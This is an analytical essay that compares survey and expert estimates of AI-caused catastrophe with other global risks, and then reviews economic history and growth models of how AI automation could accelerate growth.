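Researchers can't yet derive the probability of an AI catastrophe from tests and incidents, so they ask people for their best estimates. The newest comparison of AI with all other dangers comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, using the usual threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. They gave one figure for catastrophes directly caused by AI and another for those from any cause.

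The experts' answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the institute's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives median estimates, so half the experts gave a higher figure and half a lower one. The middle row, which makes no assumption about speed, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

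| Chance of an AI catastrophe (median expert) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI accounts for most of the risk. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total risk estimate. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. With slow progress, most of the risk would therefore come from other causes, but AI could still be the largest single danger, because nuclear war, pandemics and everything else would divide the remaining 70%.

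Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. This is an argument about AI as a risk factor, but the question was about direct causes. The 67% may therefore include some wars and pandemics that other experts would have counted separately. Experts who gave AI a lower share treated the other dangers as large risks in their own right.

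The table puts the danger at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, but these conditional forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the danger by 80%. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains, a forecast of how the economy will do if the Democrats win doesn't measure the effect of a Democratic victory, because the same events could affect both the election and the economy. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress might also be one in which governments are racing each other or have failed to regulate. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters did agree that speed itself raises the risk, since it leaves society less time to adapt.

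LEAP's best-known figure on the rapid scenario is easy to mistake for the scenario's probability. In an earlier round, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but changed the wording after readers objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would reject the rapid scenario, or while giving a 46% chance that exactly half the panel would choose it and a 54% chance that nobody would.

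The medians also don't show the large amount of disagreement and uncertainty among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Earlier estimates

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made one of the first comparisons of these risks in 2008, when they surveyed attendees at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Toby Ord published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). In a 2024 talk, he said that the risk from climate change looked lower than he had thought and that nuclear risk had grown.

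The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more elaborate exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The totals come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures for particular dangers come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

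The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The figures in the table are medians, except for Ord's.

| Year and respondents | Outcome | By | From AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
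| 2008, conference attendees | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 19% |
| 2020, Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 17% |
| 2022, XPT superforecasters | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 9.05% |
| 2022, XPT superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 1% |
| 2022, XPT experts | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% | 20% |
| 2022, XPT experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 6% |
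| 2023, AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% | Not asked |
| 2024, AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% | Not asked |

These figures don't form a trend. Experts in the XPT gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 5% four years later, but the institute had recruited different people in different ways. The two surveys of AI researchers are easier to compare because AI Impacts asked similar groups nearly the same question, and the median answer doubled in under two years. But that question covers only AI, so we can't tell from it how researchers would rank AI against nuclear war. It also includes permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, while the XPT's extinction question doesn't.

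The XPT superforecasters' low figures partly reflect doubts about how soon very capable AI would arrive. Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, they raised their median for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than experts have. The superforecasters' 2022 estimates may therefore be too low by their own reasoning. This doesn't show that the experts' figures are right, because the two groups also disagreed about what such AI would do.

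### How the ranking depends on the threshold

The XPT superforecasters rated nuclear war as more likely than AI to cause mass death but less likely to cause extinction. The table, from Hadshar, shows their median estimates up to 2100 beside Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe up to 2120.

| Danger | Catastrophe (superforecasters) | Extinction (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe (Ord) |
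|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Natural events such as asteroids and eruptions | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |

The order changes because the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Their extinction estimate was about 18% of their catastrophe estimate for AI, and under 2% for nuclear war. Participants with low estimates for AI argued, much as RAND later did, that the logistics of killing everyone would be very hard and that AI would have little reason to track down the millions of people in remote places. Those with high estimates answered that an AI could do it in many ways and might need to succeed only once.

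In the 2008 survey, too, respondents thought that nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a billion people (10% versus 5%), but that AI was more likely to cause extinction (5% versus 1%).

A 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10% of today's eight billion people has an expected toll of at least 32 million deaths (0.04 × 0.10 × 8 billion). A 0.38% chance of extinction from AI has an expected toll of about 30 million. The two are about equally bad for people alive today, but extinction is far worse if future generations count and humanity would recover from the nuclear catastrophe.

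This leaves out AI catastrophes that some people survive and nuclear wars that kill everyone. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly 10% of people, the superforecasters' figures would imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. Nuclear war would have the higher expected toll if such catastrophes killed more than about 14% of people on average. Xia's group estimated that even a war between India and Pakistan could kill a quarter of humanity, so on these forecasts nuclear war is probably the greater danger to people alive today.

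AI is a greater long-run danger than nuclear war only if civilization usually recovers from catastrophes. If humanity recovered from every AI catastrophe short of extinction, but about one in 13 nuclear catastrophes with survivors led to permanent collapse, AI and nuclear war would be equally likely to cause permanent ruin. If only one in 1,000 did, AI would be almost five times as large a danger. The forecasters didn't settle how often civilization would recover, and RAND has low confidence in anyone's answer.

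Ord also ranks AI highest, but he puts its risk at 100 times that of nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at five times. They disagree even more about which danger comes second. The superforecasters thought nuclear war seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought an engineered pandemic 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Part of the disagreement arises because Ord also counts permanent collapse and lock-in. But the wider definition should have raised his nuclear figure too, because nuclear war seems at least as likely as a pandemic to ruin civilization without killing everyone. The tournament's list doesn't include climate change, but Ord gave it a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the same as nuclear war.

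The superforecasters' estimates for particular catastrophes add up to about 8%, close to the 9.05% they gave for a catastrophe from any cause. Their extinction estimates add up to only 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians from different questions don't have to add up, and some forecasters may have been thinking of dangers that weren't on the list. People may also find it hard to tell a 0.5% chance of extinction from a 1% chance.

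Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of at least a million deaths or $100 billion of damage above 10%. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the chance of an "AI disaster", but a single power cut might meet the lowest threshold.

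Death tolls also leave out much of what people fear for the long run. The median LEAP expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction in these surveys, and the damage would be permanent only if the new regimes lasted. No comparable forecast estimates the chance of lock-in.

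The superforecasters nevertheless thought AI deserved more attention. XPT participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share in each case, except that the superforecasters' final answers gave more of the $50 billion to preventing nuclear war. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI was underfunded at the time, even though they wouldn't have given it the most money in total.

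### Who counts as an expert

No profession studies human extinction from AI the way astronomers study asteroids. A machine-learning researcher knows how the systems work but may know little about war, disease or how governments respond to a crisis. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' third survey, acknowledges that very few of its respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term effects. People who have thought about them at length often did so because they were already worried.

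This selection affected the XPT. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Each danger also had its own domain experts. The 3% estimate for extinction from AI comes from 29 AI specialists, and the corresponding 0.55% for nuclear war comes from nuclear specialists. If people tend to choose a field because they think its danger is large, each group's estimate would be too high, and the gap between the estimates wouldn't show how any one person ranks the dangers.

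Other results suggest that the experts' concern about AI is not simply a product of effective altruism. The experts' estimate for nuclear war was more than seven times the superforecasters' and more than five times Ord's, although effective altruists usually rate nuclear war well below AI as an extinction risk. Across the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so some of the disagreement seems to come from a general tendency to expect disaster. LEAP divided each person's AI estimate by their estimate for all causes, which removes part of this effect. The resulting shares, 67% and 30%, are therefore more useful for ranking the dangers than the original estimates.

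AI Impacts invites everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences and journals, to avoid choosing people for their views, but few accept. For the 2024 survey it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. Portfolio reports 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the risk question, and 51% of them gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. Those roughly 760 people are just under 4% of everyone invited. If no other invitee shared their view, the median among all invitees would be below 10%.

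A reader of the third survey, commenting on AI Impacts' post, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI never opened the invitation. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it compared the available demographic details of people who did and didn't respond in 2023, and that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. These checks show that respondents didn't pick out only the questions they cared about, but they can't show whether the people who ignored the invitation would have given the same answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk.

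The sample may also miss people with higher estimates. AI Impacts thinks it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these conferences. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of such companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. We can't tell from these interviews what a typical employee thinks, because the interviewers found their subjects through personal contacts and a large share came from safety teams.

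A self-selected group can give very different estimates from a wider one, so its average can be misleading to quote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who came to an event on AI risk at Harvard answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the event took place more than two years after the survey and its organizers had changed the question slightly.

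Researchers disagree widely even within one survey. In 2024, a quarter of respondents gave AI at most a 1% chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a quarter gave it at least 25%. Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can't defer to the field because it has no common view. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance and a 17% chance of extinction would call for very similar policies. That is a fair point about whether to act, but it doesn't help rank AI against other dangers, because the estimate for another danger could fall between the two.

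Policy preferences can't replace the missing probabilities either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. Someone could hold that view because they put the risk of extinction at 1%, because they put it at 30%, or because they worry about jobs.

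### Why debate didn't produce agreement

XPT participants exchanged arguments for months, and the institute paid them for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Experts and superforecasters ended furthest apart on AI and closest together on nuclear war. Their disagreement may depend on judgments that arguments don't easily change, such as how much weight to give a chain of reasoning about machines that don't exist yet.

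Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more ordinary explanations for the failure to converge. They worked in teams of about a dozen, mostly knew each other only by username, and wrote comments instead of talking. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting so long for feedback that he had forgotten the details when it came. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many people who might have changed someone's mind had left before the end. The failure to converge is therefore only weak evidence that the disagreement would survive a better discussion.

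The dropouts may also have affected the results. One reader pointed out that superforecasters regularly spend their free time on forecasting contests, while experts rarely join them. The experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. Nobody tested this, though they could have used a personality questionnaire.

The tournament also tried to reward accuracy on questions whose answers won't be known for decades. The institute scored participants on how well they predicted the answers of other experts and superforecasters, a method it calls reciprocal scoring. The hope is that people who understand others' views well also forecast events well. The best-scoring fifth of each group gave lower estimates. Their median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the 16 superforecasters and 0.24%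 among the five AI experts.

This favours the lower estimates, but only slightly. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, and the superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting each other. They form a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may already know what their colleagues think. A commenter also named several forecasters with strong recent records, including the group Samotsvety, who estimate AI risk to be higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter acknowledged that these were a handful of cases chosen after the fact.

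### Very small probabilities

Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods behind published probabilities of existential hazards in a 2020 paper, *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*. They judged each method by its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its practicality for researchers with limited resources, and its usefulness for policy. They found no single best method, and complained that people who work on existential risk still often cite numbers from poor applications of each one. By this standard, one person's estimate deserves less weight than a careful group exercise, though Ord's table has the advantage that one person judged all the dangers by the same definition.

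A group exercise can still fail if its members can't think clearly about such small probabilities. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", produced estimates about a million times lower than asking in percentages. A drop of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. People may associate percentages with everyday events like elections, and odds with lotteries. One reader suspected that the examples of rare events given with the question mattered more than the format.

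The institute hasn't shown that experts react the same way as the public. A staff member expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the effect in the public survey was so large that even a much smaller one could matter. If using odds made experts' estimates ten times lower, their 3% for AI extinction would become 0.3%, below the superforecasters' figure. The ranking of dangers would stay the same if every estimate fell by the same proportion, but nobody knows whether that would happen.

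Surveys of AI researchers give mixed evidence on whether wording affects answers. In 2024, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, the median date. Their answer for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098, although the two questions sound nearly equivalent. Answers to the risk question were more stable, averaging 18.2% across three versions and 18.3% on the general version alone. But these versions all used percentages, so they don't test the effect that appeared in the public survey.

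Checking small probabilities against outcomes takes a lot of data. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many independent events a 0.01% chance. By the 10% test used earlier for natural extinction, about 600 of these events would have to pass without one happening before we could rule out a true chance as high as 0.38%. Ruling out 0.1% would take about 2,300. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years and usually involve much less extreme probabilities, so their record gives little direct evidence about whether 0.38% is more accurate than 3%.

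Some critics think even the superforecasters' figures are too high. Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks on the Effective Altruism Forum, has argued that the risk of nuclear extinction is far lower than their 0.074%. His position is easier to defend for nuclear war than for AI, because models of soot and harvests give some idea of how many people would survive. If he is right, AI's lead in the extinction ranking would grow. For AI, Hadshar lists one estimate of 0.0005% for the risk of extinction by 2120, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for the broader category of existential catastrophe.

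The choice between a median and an average can change the result as much as the choice of experts. Suppose nine people give a danger a 0.1% chance and a tenth gives it 50%. The median is 0.1% and the average is about 5%. Someone who trusts all ten equally and has to decide how much to spend on the danger has reason to use the average, but if they think the tenth person is confused, they have reason to prefer the median. In the 2024 survey, the average was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The small margins of error around the XPT medians show only how precisely the institute estimated the median forecast. Each forecaster could still have been very unsure.

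Forecasts also depend on what forecasters expect people to do. Some LEAP participants gave low estimates because they expected an early warning to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. As another of Hanania's readers noted, a low estimate made for that reason is no argument against making those rules. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and that 10% doesn't seem unreasonable (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

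### Forecasts by AI models

Researchers have begun to collect the same estimates from AI models. On 10 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast from four leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 19% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Both figures are about twice those of the LEAP experts, and AI accounts for a larger share of the total, about 65% compared with 50%. Forecasts varied between models. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5's forecast was 1.5% and Astra's was 7.5%.

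The institute's main reason for taking these forecasts seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says the test compares models that keep improving with forecasts that people made in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment for this gap becomes less reliable every month. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism is sound, though incomplete. Even a fair comparison would cover only questions that resolve soon, and about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions like those in LEAP.

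The models' estimates also aren't independent of the human ones. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked language models AI Impacts' risk question word for word. The models' answer of 10% matches the human median from December 2024. Models learn from text that includes people's published estimates and the arguments for them, so they may be doing little more than repeating what they learned. A better test would be whether models that had never encountered those estimates reached similar figures from evidence about AI, weapons and disease.

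## What economic history and growth models say about computing

Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, but economists have decades of data on how computers affect the economy. They usually judge a technology by its effect on productivity, the output an economy gets from each hour of work. By that measure, computing was disappointing for much of its history, and it is debatable whether it has yet matched electricity. Its effect could become far larger if machines took over research and most other work.

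### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had grown by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973. Over the next two decades, as computers spread through offices, banks and factories, it grew about half as fast. Economists called this the productivity paradox.

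*What we get wrong about technology*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, retells an explanation that the historian Paul David offered in 1990. Electric motors were ready for American factories in the 1890s, but productivity surged only in the 1920s. A steam-powered factory ran every machine from one huge engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building and changed how people worked. General-purpose technologies may all need such changes before they greatly raise productivity.

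Computers then seemed to follow the same course. American productivity growth recovered in the mid-1990s, and Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. But growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, as smartphones and cloud computing spread. Delay can explain why the first gains came late, but it explains less well why they faded after about ten years.

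### Steam, electricity and computers compared

Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. Equipment such as computers can raise output per hour because workers have more of it or because the industry that makes it becomes more efficient. Economists estimate the first effect by multiplying the equipment's share of national income by the growth in the amount used per hour of work. If computers accounted for 5% of national income and computing power per hour of work grew by 20% a year, this effect would add one percentage point to annual growth in output per hour (0.05 × 20%).

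The economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied the method to earlier technologies. He found that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after James Watt patented his improved engine. Electricity added about one point a year in the United States in the 1920s. On these figures, computing was already adding more there between 1974 and 1990 than steam had at its peak in Britain, about 0.7 points a year, even though Solow was complaining at the time that he couldn't see its effect. In the late 1990s it added well over one point a year.

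The method has two weaknesses. It may credit most of the gain from a medicine found using computers to the drug industry, and it leaves out what people would have used if a technology had never existed. British mills could have used more water wheels in place of steam engines, so in some industries the loss from never having had steam would have been smaller than its measured contribution. In others, such as railways, the loss would have been much larger.

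### The case that computers are overrated

Robert Gordon made the fullest case against computing's importance in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Between 1870 and 1970, ordinary American households gained electric light, running water, indoor toilets, cars, telephones and antibiotics. Gordon argues that nothing since has changed daily life as much, because computers have mainly transformed entertainment, communication and the handling of information. Food, clothing, housing and transport changed much less, and airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

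In an earlier paper, Gordon offered readers a choice. They could keep only what had been invented by 2002, including laptops and the internet, or they could also have everything invented since but give up running water and indoor toilets. He expected people to keep the running water and toilets.

His productivity figures also support this view. Total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra labour, schooling and equipment can't explain) rose by about 1.9% a year in the United States between 1920 and 1970. It rose by 0.6% a year from 1970 to 1994, 1.0% from 1994 to 2004, and 0.4% from 2004 to 2014. Even in computing's best decade, 1994 to 2004, it grew at only about half the 1920–1970 rate. Ben Landau-Taylor stated the sceptics' conclusion in the title of his essay *Computers Are Overrated*.

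Computers have probably done nothing for ordinary people as valuable as the fall in infant deaths during the 20th century. About one in ten American babies died before their first birthday in 1915, compared with about one in 50 in 1970. Clean water, better food and medicine caused most of the decline.

A common reply is that the statistics miss much of the value of free digital services. National accounts record what people pay, so a free search engine or map counts for little more than its advertising revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots. The value to users was substantially higher than the companies' revenue. But the accounts also missed much of the value of earlier inventions, such as antibiotics and running water.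 Counting unmeasured benefits would improve computing's standing only if those benefits were larger for computing than for the earlier inventions, and few people would say that this is true of a free map.

Gordon's comparison sets one technology against a group of them. Computing could be more important than steam and still matter less than electricity, engines, plumbing and medicine combined. It may also be too early to judge. The first electronic general-purpose computers are about 80 years old, and in 1849, 80 years after Watt's patent, steam's largest contribution to growth was just about to begin. But the comparison with steam can't show that computing's largest contribution is still to come, since a technology that had run out of uses would also show small gains after 80 years.

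Computing's effects so far put it alongside steam and electricity, and the sceptics have a good case that it isn't the most consequential technology of the past 150 years. Any argument for ranking it above other technologies has to rely on what it may do next.

### How automation could speed up growth

Most growth models contain ideas, labour and capital. Everyone can use a new idea at once, and people can use this year's output to build more machines. But populations grow slowly however much anyone invests. Ideas also get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. Slow workforce growth therefore limits how fast the economy can grow. If AI could do any job a person can do, companies could buy more labour as they now buy machines, and this limit would disappear.

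Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put this into a two-part model. The first part is

Y = A × K^β

where Y is output, A is the level of ideas, and K is everything that investment can increase. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K. Today K means machines and buildings, and β is about 0.3. If AI replaced human labour, K would include digital workers, and β would be close to 1.

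The second part is how much ideas respond to research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an exponent of 0.32, estimated from American data, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25% (2^0.32 = 1.25). Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 exceeds 1.

Suppose an economy doubles both K and its research effort.

| Situation | β | Effect of doubling K | Effect of better ideas | Output rises |
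|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour is fixed | 0.3 | 1.23 times | 1.25 times | 1.5-fold |
| Break-even | 0.68 | 1.60 times | 1.25 times | 2-fold |
| AI can do all work | 1 | 2 times | 1.25 times | 2.5-fold |

In the first row, doubling investment yields only 50% more, so growth fades unless the population grows. In the last row, the economy gets back more than it put in and can invest more in the next round. This also holds for any β above 0.68, so digital workers don't have to be perfect substitutes for people.

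How soon growth takes off depends on its starting rate. Suppose β is 1, people reinvest a constant share of output, and ideas respond immediately. If K takes 20 years to double at first, output initially grows by about 4% a year. Each doubling then takes about 20% less time than the one before, so the next three take 16, 13 and 10 years. Output growth passes 30% a year after roughly 85 years. If the first doubling took five years instead, growth would pass 30% in under ten years. In both cases the equations eventually give infinite output, so the model must leave out something, such as limited land or energy, that would stop growth first.

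A growth rate of 30% a year is the usual threshold for "explosive growth". At that rate an economy doubles every 2.6 years and becomes about 14 times as large in a decade.

### How cheap and how complete automation would have to be

Explosive growth might be possible without new ideas if AI workers were cheap. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu hold ideas constant and estimate the cost of adding AI workers. They combine the price of computer hardware with an estimate of how much computation a human brain does, and get about $15,000 for an AI system that does one person's work. At that cost, growth could exceed 30% a year if the economy invested about 20% of its output, an investment rate Western countries have often reached.

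The brain estimate is very uncertain. If it were ten times higher, each digital worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its output. But the price of computation had been halving about every 2.5 years, and at that pace the cost would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The model leaves out the robots that physical work would require, and it assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency.

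Some tasks might resist automation for a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI makes 90% of tasks almost free and people do the remaining 10%. Everyone moves to those remaining tasks, so each gets ten times as much labour. With moderately severe bottlenecks, output rises 100-fold. If AI automated only half of all tasks, the same calculation would give a fourfold rise. For growth to average more than 30% a year, the 100-fold rise would have to happen within about 17 years, and the fourfold rise within about five.

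These figures assume practically unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far too few for that assumption to hold. They also admit that nobody knows what share of tasks would remain unautomated, and that a large rise in output could take many decades.

They examine nine objections and find none decisive. Regulation is among the most serious, because training large AI systems takes a lot of hardware, which governments can find. But they expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, because the military and economic rewards would tempt countries to break agreements. Land and energy could also become bottlenecks. The objection that many people would refuse goods made by AI seems weaker, because most buyers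 rarely know or ask who did the work.

History offers this argument some support. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* points out that the growth rate of world output has risen over the past two thousand years. One of the blog's readers objects that the data since 1950 show growth at a fairly steady rate. The model can explain both. Growth sped up while more output supported more people, who had more ideas, and it stopped speeding up when birth rates fell. AI workers would restore the old pattern. This explanation fits the data, but the data on output in the distant past are poor, and economists who think institutions drive growth can explain the same centuries differently.

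### Why the estimates are so far apart

The economist Daron Acemoglu reaches a very different result in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. A saving of 14.4% on tasks that make up 4.6% of the economy would raise productivity by 0.66%, which the working-paper version, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, gives as the upper limit for the total gain over ten years. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he expects AI to make American GDP 1.1 to 1.6% larger over the decade. Even without that gain, the economy would grow by 34% over the decade at its average rate since 1947, about 3% a year.

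| Source | Period | What it assumes about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | It makes some existing tasks cheaper | GDP 1.1 to 1.6% larger |
| Tom Davidson (2021) | To 2100 | People develop sufficiently advanced AI | 30% chance of growth above 30% a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | To 2100 | No condition | About an even chance of wide automation and growth above 30% a year |

Davidson's figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of his report. Erdil and Besiroglu's own forecast is bolder because they reach even odds without assuming that advanced AI arrives.

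Acemoglu and the others are mostly answering different questions. He estimates how AI will affect existing tasks within ten years, while they ask what happens if AI can eventually do nearly everything, including research. His method also works only for small changes. If AI made 90% of tasks free, his method would give a gain of 90%, while the bottleneck model gives a 100-fold increase because it lets people move to the remaining tasks. So his estimate could be right for the next ten years but badly misleading about the century. They disagree mainly over how soon, if ever, AI will go from being a tool for certain tasks to a substitute for workers in general.

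Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, built a growth model called *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment in chips and research enables AI to do more tasks, which raises output and funds more investment. Users choose how much computing power full automation would require and how well AI can stand in for people, so *GATE* is better for finding out which assumptions produce explosive growth than for predicting it. It leaves out shortages of training data and the new kinds of work that might appear as old ones disappear. It also assumes, unrealistically, that a single benevolent planner makes every investment decision.

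### What companies report in 2026

So far, AI's measured effect on companies looks more like Acemoglu's estimate. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. That productivity gain is small compared with the explosive-growth forecasts, but its yearly rate is about seven times Acemoglu's upper limit, though the two measures of productivity may differ.

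People who work with AI every day describe much larger effects. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures output that customers want. People often misjudge their own productivity, and a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. The gap between these reports and the lack of change at companies could mean that AI is following electricity's path, with most firms adopting it before they reorganize their work, as factories once replaced the steam engine but kept the belts. It could also mean that the gains are confined to programming.

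### Whether AI research can feed itself

Explosive growth would probably come sooner if AI first sped up research on AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster without more human researchers or computing hardware. Automating the research would not guarantee this, because discoveries could still get harder to make, as Thorstad argued.

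Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient for each 1% of extra research effort. The paper estimates it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is about 6.5 when capability is measured on Epoch's index, which combines many AI tests into one score, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The middle number must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

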